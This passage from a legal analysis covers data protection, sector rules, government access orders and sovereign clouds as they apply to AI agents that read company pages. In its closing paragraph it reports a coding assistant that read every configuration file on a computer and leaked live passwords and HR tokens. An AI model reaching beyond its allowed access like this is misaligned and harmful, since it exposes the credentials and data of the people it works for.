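The Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. In 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, sold the Spanish bank Banco Popular to Banco Santander as an alternative to ordinary insolvency proceedings. The SRB later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to the names. Several people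 complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

The court held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no means reasonably likely to identify the people concerned. It remained personal data for the SRB, which held the codes. The court judged the duty to inform people from the SRB's position when it collected the comments, so the SRB had to mention Deloitte regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

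The manufacturer would therefore still have to tell its employees about the provider, and it would keep all its other duties as a controller. Whether the payroll page is personal data for the provider depends on what else the provider can see. The provider knows which company owns the account. It may also receive emails in which colleagues use first names, a staff photo in a screenshot, or the entry for the only toolmaker on the night shift. Deloitte received a limited set of comments, while an agent keeps sending new pages that may fill in the gaps in earlier ones. A provider would have difficulty showing that it cannot identify anyone from those pages.

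The judgment also did not decide whether sending coded data abroad is a transfer if the recipient cannot identify anyone. The court assessed the duty to inform based on the sender's knowledge, which suggests that it could be. The opposite argument is that Chapter V protects people from what happens to their data abroad, and a recipient that cannot identify them can do little harm. Until a court or the EDPB settles this, the manufacturer would be safer to treat sending coded pages as a transfer and use the coding as an additional safeguard.

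In November 2025, the Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The EDPB and the EDPS objected. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

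The amendments have not become law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They want to keep the current definition and add wording on pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, and negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until it does. Its work has since stalled because its largest group, the European People's Party, is divided, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a report by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. For now, the manufacturer has to apply the existing definition as the court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*.

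## Rules for health, finance, trade secrets and national security

The GDPR applies to almost every company that handles personal data in Europe. Other rules apply only to certain companies or certain kinds of information, so a rule that applies to a hospital or bank may not apply to the manufacturer, even if it uses the same agent. Some of these rules depend on where the data goes, and others on who can see it.

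### Health records under HIPAA

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the clearinghouses that convert their billing data. It protects the identifiable health information these organisations hold, but not the records they keep as employers, so a sick note in a US payroll system usually falls outside HIPAA, even at a hospital. The law does apply when a hospital's billing clerk has an agent compare insurance claims with patient files.

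An outside company that handles such files for the hospital is a "business associate", and the hospital must sign a business associate agreement with it before sharing them. The US health department (HHS) includes cloud companies that store only encrypted data and have no key. HHS exempts services that only transmit data, such as the postal service, but a model provider also processes the data it receives. A provider with zero data retention is probably still a business associate.

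The agreement limits how the provider may use the files and requires it to protect them, report security incidents, and return or destroy them when the agreement ends, where feasible. A hospital that uses a provider without an agreement breaks the law even if nothing leaks. HHS reached a settlement with Oregon Health & Science University, which had stored the data of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without such an agreement.

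HIPAA gives customers less insight into the provider than Article 28 of the GDPR, because a hospital has no right to audit unless it negotiates one. In January 2025, HHS proposed that business associates verify certain safeguards in writing at least once every 12 months, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. HHS has since moved the expected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

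Hosting data in a particular region does little for compliance. HHS allows a hospital to store data outside the United States if it has an agreement with the hosting provider and considers the location in its risk analysis, for example if hacking is more common there. Storage inside the United States is also unlawful without an agreement.

It is harder for the hospital to work out which features the agreement covers. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT Enterprise with a "Regulated Workspace", and the API with modified retention, among others. API customers do not need an enterprise contract to sign the agreement, but OpenAI requires an established history of API use before they can enrol themselves. Anthropic covers its API and its Enterprise plan only after the customer accepts the agreement and either party activates the HIPAA settings.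 The table assumes that the hospital has completed these steps and the separate configuration for Anthropic's desktop products.

| Agent feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the user's own screen | Covered for Codex on Windows | Covered through the API; unavailable in the desktop products |
| Working in the provider's cloud | Covered, except for browser use and network access | Unavailable |
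| Extension in the user's Chrome browser | Not on the list of covered features | Can be turned on, but not covered |
| Connections to mail and file services | Covered, but not necessarily the outside service | Can be turned on, but not covered |
| Memory | Shared memory covered; "improved memory", which draws on past chats, not covered | Covered in the desktop products, where it stays on the user's computer |

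The hospital's developers can thus build an agent on Anthropic's API that clicks through patient files under the agreement, but a clerk who uses Claude in Chrome for the same job is not covered by it. OpenAI also excludes tasks that start automatically after an event in a connected app, such as the arrival of an email. An administrator can switch on many of the excluded features for other work, so staff may have access to features they are not allowed to use with patient data.

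The agreements do not require zero retention. OpenAI lets API customers process health data through the listed interfaces even if OpenAI stores some of that data, and Anthropic's agreement covers models with 30-day storage. OpenAI uses its own index for web searches in eligible workspaces and sends no queries to outside search companies, which closes one of the gaps in its residency commitments.

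HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard limits billing staff to the information the task requires, even when they use a covered feature. An agent that reads a whole medical history to check one invoice could violate the standard.

### Banks and insurers under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025, as Luxembourg's financial regulator, CSSF (2025), reminded the companies it supervises. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies that buy digital services from outside providers. A hosted model counts as a digital service even if it processes no confidential data, although the strictest duties depend on how important the function it supports is.

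DORA's Article 30 requires the whole contract to be in one written document. The contract must name the regions or countries where the provider and its subcontractors perform the service and where they process and store data, and the provider must announce any change in advance (Advisera, *Article 30*). It must also protect confidentiality and guarantee that the bank can recover its data if the provider becomes insolvent (Springlex, *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*). The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.30* also lists the provider's duties to help during incidents, free or at a price agreed beforehand, and to cooperate with the authorities.

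DORA does not require a bank to keep its data in the EU, but its duty to name locations is hard to meet with global routing, because "any available geography" identifies no country. Anthropic's US-only setting could therefore be easier to describe in a DORA contract than its default, even though it sends every request to the United States. The bank would still need to assess the risks of processing there, and the GDPR's transfer rules would apply to personal data.

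Stricter terms apply if the agent supports a "critical or important function", one whose failure would materially harm the bank's finances, services or compliance. Approving payments could qualify, but reconciling staff absences probably would not. For critical functions, the bank needs unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, according to *DORA Contractual Requirements* by the compliance company Bastion. It also needs an exit plan with a transition period long enough to move to another provider or bring the work in-house. An agent whose memory, saved sessions and tools are all kept with one provider is harder to move than one that sends pages to an interchangeable model, so a bank should test the exit plan before it depends on the agent.

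A bank might buy an agent from a software company, and the agent might send pages to a model provider that rents servers from a cloud company. For critical functions, the bank's contract with the seller must state whether the seller may subcontract and on what conditions. An EU technical standard from 2025 requires the bank to assess the risks of subcontracting first, and lets it end the contract if the seller makes a material change to the subcontracting despite the bank's objection. The European Commission rejected a draft article that would have made banks monitor the entire chain, saying that the supervisors who wrote it had exceeded their mandate. A bank still has to understand the chain, but it relies heavily on the seller to describe it.

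DORA also puts some technology companies under direct EU supervision. The first list, from November 2025, has 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but no specialist model developer. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon is therefore dealing with a supervised company, but that supervision doesn't guarantee how a particular model service handles the bank's data.

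### Trade secrets

A trade secret can lose its legal protection if its owner was careless, whereas patient files stay protected even after a leak. US federal law requires the owner to take "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the EU's 2016 directive requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances". Neither test includes a requirement about server location, so a confidentiality contract with a provider in Ohio may protect a secret better than a consumer account hosted in Frankfurt.

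The leading US decision on AI is *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, from 5 January 2026. Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, accused OpenAI of taking AI frameworks she had developed in ChatGPT. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, because she had described no measures to keep the frameworks secret and had shared them with a company that had no duty of confidentiality. She replied that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of ChatGPT's output, but the judge held that owning information does not make it secret. Her argument that the terms were coercive did not help her either.

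*Trinidad* is good evidence about consumer accounts but weak evidence about business contracts, because the plaintiff had no business contract. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) calls it an open question whether an enterprise licence alone is a reasonable measure. The argument in favour is that a provider's promise not to disclose or train on the data works much like a consultant's non-disclosure agreement, which courts have long accepted, and that independent auditors check the provider's security. An opponent could point out that Anthropic keeps some content for abuse monitoring even under zero data retention. IPWatchdog expects courts to also ask who had access, what staff were allowed to enter and whether they were trained.

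The analogy between model providers and consultants seems sound, since businesses could hardly use outside email or cloud storage if every disclosure to a supplier destroyed a trade secret. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has taken a flexible view of what counts as reasonable protection. It let a claim over software code proceed because the owner had alleged that employees signed confidentiality agreements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*. However, the case was only at the pleading stage and did not concern a model provider.

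European courts do not appear to have decided a comparable case. The German law firm SZA warns in *AI Tools as a Threat to Trade Secrets* (2026) that companies risk losing protection under Germany's trade secrets act if staff enter confidential information into outside AI tools. Much would depend on the manufacturer's contract. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI?* (2026) recommends terms that ban training on customer data, restrict human review, require confidentiality, and grant deletion and audit rights.

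Agents make such controls harder to follow. A person who pastes a formula into a chat has chosen to send it, but the payroll agent may open a supplier's price list simply because it is in the mailbox. If the supplier shared the prices under an agreement that bars disclosure to third parties, the manufacturer may breach that agreement even if its contract with the provider is excellent. IPWatchdog advises against banning AI altogether because a ban would encourage staff to use personal accounts. An approved tool with restricted access to mailboxes and folders would give the manufacturer better evidence that it took reasonable steps.

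### The US bulk data rule and export controls

The US Justice Department's bulk sensitive data rule, 28 CFR Part 202, restricts access to Americans' data by people and companies linked to "countries of concern". As issued in January 2025, it lists China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The main provisions took effect in April 2025. The rule applies to US companies and anyone in the United States, so the German manufacturer's American subsidiary would have to comply.

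The rule applies above certain thresholds, counted over 12 months: 10,000 people for health or financial data, 1,000 devices for precise locations and 100 people for human genomes. Certain data related to the US government is covered in any quantity. Encrypted or anonymised data still counts towards these thresholds, whereas HIPAA stops applying to properly de-identified information.

Suppose the American subsidiary has 12,000 employees and its agent reads all their sick leave records over a year. If a company based in China operates the servers that run the model, the service is a restricted transaction, even if those servers are in Frankfurt. The subsidiary could use it only under federal security requirements designed to keep the Chinese company from seeing identifiable, readable data. An ordinary model server has to process the records as readable text, so the two companies would find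 it very hard to comply. Running a downloaded Chinese model on the subsidiary's own servers avoids the problem, provided nobody covered by the rule can access the data there.

Even an American provider may be giving a covered person access to bulk data if an engineer who lives in Shanghai can open its logs. A Chinese citizen who lives in Ohio, however, normally counts as a US person under this rule.

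The US arms export rules (ITAR) cover technical data on weapons and other defence articles, such as a drawing of a missile part. Showing that drawing to a foreign person counts as an export, even inside the United States. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign persons, but an engineer on a temporary work visa does. A separate set of rules, the EAR, treats controlled civilian and dual-use technology in much the same way. Running the model only on US servers therefore keeps the drawing in the country but doesn't ensure that only authorised people see it.

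Both sets of rules exclude unclassified data that stays encrypted from sender to intended recipient, provided no third party gets the means to decrypt it and other conditions are met. This exclusion helps with cloud backups but not with ordinary inference. The US government interprets opening a file as a release, but not merely being able to open it. A defence supplier therefore needs a service whose administrators are all authorised, and logs that show who opened which files.

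If the German manufacturer receives such a drawing from a US customer, sending it to a provider in Frankfurt can still require US permission, because ITAR also controls transfers to a new party within the same country. EU law also treats sending dual-use technology out of the EU electronically as an export. A transfer can therefore need a licence even if the drawing contains no personal data and the GDPR does not apply.

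### China and India

China, like the EU under the GDPR, requires a legal route for exporting personal data, but it also applies numerical thresholds and government review. Its personal information law offers three routes: a security assessment by the internet regulator, a standard contract filed with the authorities, or certification. Since March 2024, a company has generally needed none of them to export non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people in a calendar year. Exporting sensitive data, which includes health data, normally requires a contract or certification if it covers fewer than 10,000 people, and a security assessment if it covers 10,000 or more. Data that the authorities class as "important" needs a security assessment even if it isn't personal data.

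If the manufacturer's plant in Suzhou sent the sick leave records of 900 employees to a model in Germany, it would normally need a contract or certification. An exemption covers exports necessary for managing staff under lawful labour rules or a collective agreement. It is doubtful that payroll makes a foreign model "necessary" when a Chinese one could do the same work. Hosting the model in China avoids the export only if nobody abroad can open the data, because remote access counts as an export, much as it does under the GDPR.

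India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows transfers to any country unless the government restricts them, so companies don't need an equivalent of an adequacy decision. The Act's main duties start in May 2027, under the timetable published in November 2025. Until then, rules from 2011 allow companies to send sensitive data abroad if the recipient ensures the same level of protection and either the person has consented or a contract with that person requires the transfer. The newer rules let the government require "significant" companies to keep specified data in India and set conditions on making data available to foreign states.

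India's central bank is stricter about payments. Since 2018, payment companies have had to store full transaction data only in India. They may process it abroad, but must delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours of the payment, whichever comes first. A model provider could therefore run the model in another country, but could break the rule by keeping payment data there in ordinary abuse logs for 30 days.

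### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers it when an agent reads a page | Main demand concerning the provider | Does regional hosting satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Patient information held by a healthcare provider, insurer or clearinghouse | A business associate agreement that covers the feature used | No; location is only part of the risk analysis |
| DORA | A financial company uses a hosted model, whatever the page contains | Named locations, data recovery and, for critical functions, audits and an exit plan | No; it only makes the locations easier to name |
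| Trade secret law | Valuable information that its owner keeps secret | Confidentiality terms as part of the owner's reasonable steps | No; access and contract terms matter more |
| US bulk data rule | Sensitive data on Americans above a threshold, or certain government-related data | No access for covered persons, unless an exemption or the security requirements allow it | No; ownership and staff access also count |
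| US export controls | Controlled technical data | No release to an unauthorised foreign person | No; a release inside the US can be an export |
| Chinese transfer rules | Personal or "important" data leaves China or is opened from abroad | A security assessment, standard contract or certification, unless exempt | Yes for the transfer rules, if nobody abroad has access |
| Indian transfer rules | Personal data leaves India; payment data has its own rule | Compliance with any government restriction; prompt deletion of payment data abroad | Usually unnecessary; for payment data, yes if all copies stay in India |

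## Court orders, foreign governments and sovereign clouds

Courts address a disclosure order to a company, which then has to retrieve the data from wherever it is stored. US courts ask whether the company has "possession, custody, or control" of the data. If a provider's staff in Seattle can download a transcript from a server in Frankfurt, the provider controls that transcript, and a US judge can order the provider to produce it.

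Microsoft challenged this principle in court after US prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's emails in 2013. It refused to hand over messages stored in Dublin because the law behind the warrant did not mention data abroad. A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018.

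### What US authorities can demand

The CLOUD Act requires providers to preserve or disclose the data they control, whether it is inside or outside the United States. It applies to companies that offer communication, storage or computer processing services to the public and are subject to US jurisdiction. That probably includes companies that run models for customers, and it can include a European company that does enough business in the United States.

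The Act serves criminal investigations. To obtain the content of a conversation, prosecutors generally need a warrant, which a judge issues only if there is probable cause to believe the search will produce evidence of a crime. They can get login records by meeting a lower standard, and basic account details with a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's prior approval. A court can also forbid the provider from telling the customer about the request.

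A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order. The CLOUD Act has a procedure for conflicts with foreign law, but only for countries that have an agreement with the United States under the Act. In 2025, the UK and Australia had one and the EU was still negotiating. Without an agreement, the judge weighs the two countries' interests case by case. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a US court can order disclosure even when a foreign law forbids it.

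Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act serves intelligence gathering, and no judge approves its individual targets. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets and handle what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, reviews these procedures and can approve them for up to a year. The agencies then select foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be abroad and direct providers to help collect their communications. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

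A provider can challenge a directive before the same court. If the court orders the provider to comply and it disobeys, the court can hold it in contempt. In 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that can receive directives. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, described them in testimony to Congress as "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations".

An intelligence agency is unlikely to be interested in a toolmaker's sick note. The manufacturer is more exposed if one of its business contacts is a target, because the agency could collect that person's messages with the clerk. The estimate of targets does not show which providers supplied data or whether any of it came from AI services.

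### Section 702 in December 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. Congress had postponed the expiry from 30 April but did not renew the law. The court had already approved a new one-year certification in March, and the law's transition rules keep existing orders and directives valid until they expire. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

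Some members of Congress doubted that providers would cooperate for that long. Providers had told Congress in 2024 that the court's approval alone would not be enough for them, the Washington Times (2026) reported the day before the lapse. Senator Mark Warner warned that they would stop supplying data if they lost legal protection against lawsuits. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the transition rules expressly preserve that protection. The surveillance court also ruled in 2008 that it could still enforce directives issued under an expired predecessor of Section 702. A provider that refused would therefore have a weak case.

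The government has asked Congress to restore Section 702. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes over in January. Representative Jim Himes, a supporter of the programme, expects a later renewal to produce "a very different 702". Civil liberties groups oppose using the defence bill, as Guariglia (2026) explains in *EFF to Congress*. As of 4 December, Congress had not renewed Section 702.

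Congress is mainly debating whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. A warrant rule would not protect the manufacturer's German employees. They would gain more if the law stayed repealed, because after March the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two senators have already suggested that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

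### What European law forbids

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court judgment or official decision demanding personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Under such a treaty, a US prosecutor, for example, asks the German authorities for the data, and they decide under German law whether to obtain it. Article 48 does not affect the GDPR's other grounds for transfer, so a company may sometimes disclose data without a treaty.

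The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024* (2025) explain when a company may give personal data to a foreign authority that requests it. According to Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities*, the request itself is neither a legal basis for processing the data nor a ground for transferring it. The company needs both, and an international agreement can provide them. Otherwise, it must find a legal basis elsewhere in the GDPR and a transfer ground in Chapter V, such as one of the narrow exceptions in Article 49. The final guidelines also discuss processors that receive a request, and US parent companies that receive one and ask their European subsidiary for the data. A payroll agent's provider could well be in either position.

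The EU Data Act has a similar rule for data that is not personal, such as the supplier's prices in the clerk's mailbox. Since September 2025, cloud providers have had to take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data held in the EU if disclosure would break EU or national law. Without an international agreement, a provider may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and proportionate, and allows a court to review the provider's objections and consider the interests that EU law protects. The provider must then disclose as little as the request permits, and tell the customer beforehand unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement. Providers must also publish which jurisdiction their infrastructure falls under and describe their protective measures.

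These duties can leave a provider without a lawful choice. Suppose US prosecutors suspect the manufacturer's supplier of bribery and serve a warrant on the provider's US parent for the agent's transcripts stored in Frankfurt. A US court can hold the parent in contempt if it refuses, but a European regulator can fine its subsidiary up to €20 million or 4% of the group's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for handing over employees' data without a basis in EU law. The provider can challenge the warrant, point to the treaty procedure, or ask the prosecutors to approach the manufacturer instead. If these all fail, the provider has to decide which law to break. The manufacturer may never learn of the choice if the order is secret.

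Certification under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework does not excuse a provider from obeying such an order.

### How Microsoft answered the French Senate

When Anton Carniaux testified in June 2025, the senators asked him to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US authorities without French agreement. He answered "No, I can't guarantee that", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *French Data Under U.S. Firms Is Not Protected From U.S. Government Access*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* gives Microsoft's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

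Carniaux and his colleague Pierre Lagarde also repeated Microsoft's commitment to challenge US demands for European data, according to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*. Microsoft said such orders were very rare and, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*, that none had affected a European company in recent years.

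Microsoft has a commercial interest in this account, but it also publishes regular figures on criminal requests, and its witness would take a serious risk by making a false statement under oath. The evidence is weaker for intelligence orders, because US law lets companies report them only in broad ranges, and an executive in France might not know about a classified directive to the parent company.

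### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A private lawsuit can also override a provider's deletion promises. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's output logs for copies of their articles and for evidence of users getting around paywalls. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI filed an objection three weeks later, calling the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, 2025).

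OpenAI normally removes deleted chats and API logs within 30 days, but it had to keep them indefinitely. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists who was affected.

| Covered by the order | Exempt |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| ChatGPT Team, the plan for smaller businesses | |
| API without zero data retention | API with zero data retention |

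The two main exemptions existed for different reasons. OpenAI stored nothing for API customers with zero data retention, so it had nothing to preserve. It did store Enterprise conversations, but the court clarified on 27 May that the order excluded them. Team accounts were not exempt. If a payroll clerk on a Team account deleted a conversation about sick leave that summer, OpenAI still had to keep it.

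OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Until then, OpenAI had evidently been keeping European users' deleted chats too because of a US copyright case. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving output from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had listed, wherever the users were.

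In October, OpenAI said the remaining data dated from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it. At that time, it did not plan to give this data to the publishers or the court.

The parties also fought over which chats the publishers could read. The publishers first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a one-sided account of the case. They later asked for a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce only the chats that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered the company to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and she refused to reconsider in December, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

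District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the reasoning that chats without any of the publishers' content could still matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without a licence. Wang had found users' privacy sufficiently protected because the logs had been reduced from tens of billions to 20 million, identifying details were removed, and a court order restricted how the parties could use the data. OpenAI complied, under access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. It complained that the judge and the Times had relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case.

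The sample consisted of consumer chats, so the ruling did not expose business customers. It does show that a user's deletion settings offer little protection once a court considers the records relevant. The safeguards are also limited for text like a payroll page, where a job title and a date can identify someone even after names are removed.

### Legal privilege

Some material is protected from disclosure that a court could otherwise order. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Both matter when an agent works in a mailbox that contains advice from the company's lawyers.

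The first major ruling on AI and privilege came from a fraud case. Bradley Heppner, a former executive, used Claude to write reports on his possible defence after learning that he was the target of an investigation. His lawyers had not directed him to do this, though he later gave them the reports. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read them.

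Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of the three requirements for attorney-client privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy for users allowed it to train on inputs and outputs and to disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. Whether Heppner had sought legal advice was a closer question, but he had not used Claude at his lawyers' request, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Heppner had also waived privilege over any privileged information from his lawyers that he typed into Claude. The work product doctrine did not apply either, because his lawyers had not told him to prepare the documents, which did not reflect their strategy at the time.

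Other judges see work product differently. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* cites *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in which a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected AI-assisted material. The plaintiff represented herself, and the federal rule for civil cases expressly protects documents that either a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation. On this view, disclosing material to a software company waives the protection only if it makes the material likely to reach the opponent. Rakoff had rejected a similar reading from another judge in his own district, so US trial courts remain divided.

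Neither case involved a business account. Heppner used the consumer version of Claude, as O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) notes, and the court's finding on confidentiality depended partly on that version's terms. A business contract that bans training and requires confidentiality would remove much of the basis for that finding. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the claim that any use of AI waives privilege, and McDermott's *Using AI without waiving privilege* (2026) also reads the decision narrowly.

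Even a better contract would not make Claude a lawyer, so an HR manager who asks an agent on their own initiative whether a dismissal is lawful may have no privilege under any account. Rakoff suggested that the result might differ if a lawyer directed the work, because Claude might then resemble an expert acting as the lawyer's agent. The manufacturer's hardest case is an existing email from its lawyers that the payroll agent opens by accident. The manufacturer can argue that a provider bound to secrecy is like the company that hosts its mail, but *Heppner* does not settle this. It can avoid the problem by keeping legal correspondence out of the agent's mailbox.

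### Three kinds of sovereign cloud

European customers can try to avoid foreign orders by choosing a cloud that a foreign parent does not control. Sellers call several quite different arrangements "sovereign".

| Arrangement | Example | What the US company gives up | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European subsidiary of a US company | AWS European Sovereign Cloud, opened in Germany in January 2026 | Daily operation by staff outside the EU | Whether the parent still controls the data |
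| Local company that licenses US software | Bleu, set up by Orange and Capgemini to offer Microsoft's services | Ownership, operation and possession of the data | Whether updates or support could give the US company access |
| Wholly European provider | OVHcloud | Everything, apart from any parts the provider buys from it | Whether the provider's foreign business exposes it to foreign orders |

AWS runs its European cloud through German companies that Amazon owns, with staff in the EU and separate systems for logins and billing. To decide whether a parent company must produce its subsidiary's documents, some US courts ask whether it has the legal right to obtain them, while others ask whether it can obtain them in practice. Amazon could argue that it meets neither test if the German managers have to refuse its requests and the systems give nobody in the United States access. An opponent could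 reply that Amazon, as the owner, can replace the managers and have engineers change the systems. A court would have to examine the actual arrangement, so a customer cannot know in advance how it would rule.

With Bleu, Microsoft should have no customer data to produce if it receives an order. The remaining concern is the software. An update could contain a hidden function that sends data out. The operator can inspect updates before installing them, but nobody can completely rule this out for software of that size. The US government could also restrict Microsoft from supplying updates, which would endanger the service more than confidentiality. SecNumCloud, France's security certification for clouds, limits non-EU shareholders to 24% each and 39% together.

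A European-owned provider can still face foreign demands for data, as OVHcloud has in Canada. In 2024, Canadian police obtained an order for account data that the French company held on servers in France, the UK and Australia. OVHcloud objected that direct disclosure would violate French law and that the police should use the treaty procedure. An Ontario court upheld the order in September 2025 on the basis that the company does business in Canada, and OVHcloud sought further review. Foreign courts would find it harder to compel a European provider that has no business abroad.

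The manufacturer also has to check that the model itself runs in the sovereign cloud. If the agent's software runs at Bleu but sends each page to a model operated by a US company, that company can be ordered to hand over whatever it keeps. A wholly European provider can still read the payroll page, and has to hand it over if a German court demands it.

### Who holds the keys

Customers can reduce what any order yields by encrypting stored data with keys the provider does not have. If the customer creates a key but uploads it to the provider's key service, the provider's systems can still use it, and a court may be able to order the provider to do so. With external key management, the main key stays on a device the customer controls. The provider's service must send a request to that device whenever it needs to open a file, and the customer can refuse. An authority that wants to read the stored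 transcripts of a manufacturer's pay run then has to go to the manufacturer for the key.

After a grand jury subpoena in October 2026, the encrypted messaging service Signal could supply only the dates when the account was created and last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Signal's servers don't need access to the text of messages to deliver them.

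An ordinary model server does have to read them. Even if the key stays on the customer's device, the device has to unlock the HR page for the server, and withdrawing the key afterwards does not undo what the server has read. If the customer withholds the key from the start, the server cannot answer.

Customer-held keys protect past conversations from an order for stored data, and zero data retention can leave the provider with nothing to hand over. Neither stops the provider from copying new pages as they arrive if a government lawfully compels it to. Preventing that would require protected hardware.

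## Documented leaks and where each one happened

In the leaks on public record, employees pasted secrets into a chatbot, a provider left a database open, or an intruder stole a login. None involved a court or government ordering a company to hand over data. The evidence varies in strength. In some cases an outsider demonstrably took the data. In others a company left it open to anyone, and only the people who reported the problem are known to have looked at it. A few cases are weaknesses that researchers demonstrated in their own tests.

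### What people and agents hand over

The best-known case, and one of the oldest, occurred at Samsung in early 2023. Gizmodo's *Oops* reported that employees gave ChatGPT confidential information at least three times, weeks after the company had lifted a ban on the chatbot. One pasted source code from a faulty semiconductor database and asked for a fix. Fortune (2023) reported that another shared an entire meeting to get the minutes written, and that Samsung had banned such tools again, this time temporarily. The material reached OpenAI's servers, but there is no public evidence that it went further.

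Most figures on how often such leaks happen come from companies that sell software to block them. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Nearly half of the employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, such as by uploading sensitive company information to free public tools. The study is not fully independent, because the accounting firm KPMG, which advises companies on AI, took part in it. The survey also relies on what people were willing to admit and dates from the winter of 2024–25, before office agents were common.

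An agent can disclose data without the user ever deciding to share it. In the AgBench tests, most of the sensitive items reached the cloud model that did the planning without anyone pasting them in. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the settings on the computer and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, which contained access tokens for an HR system, among other things. The account seems to come from NordLayer, a security vendor, and does not show how common such behaviour is.

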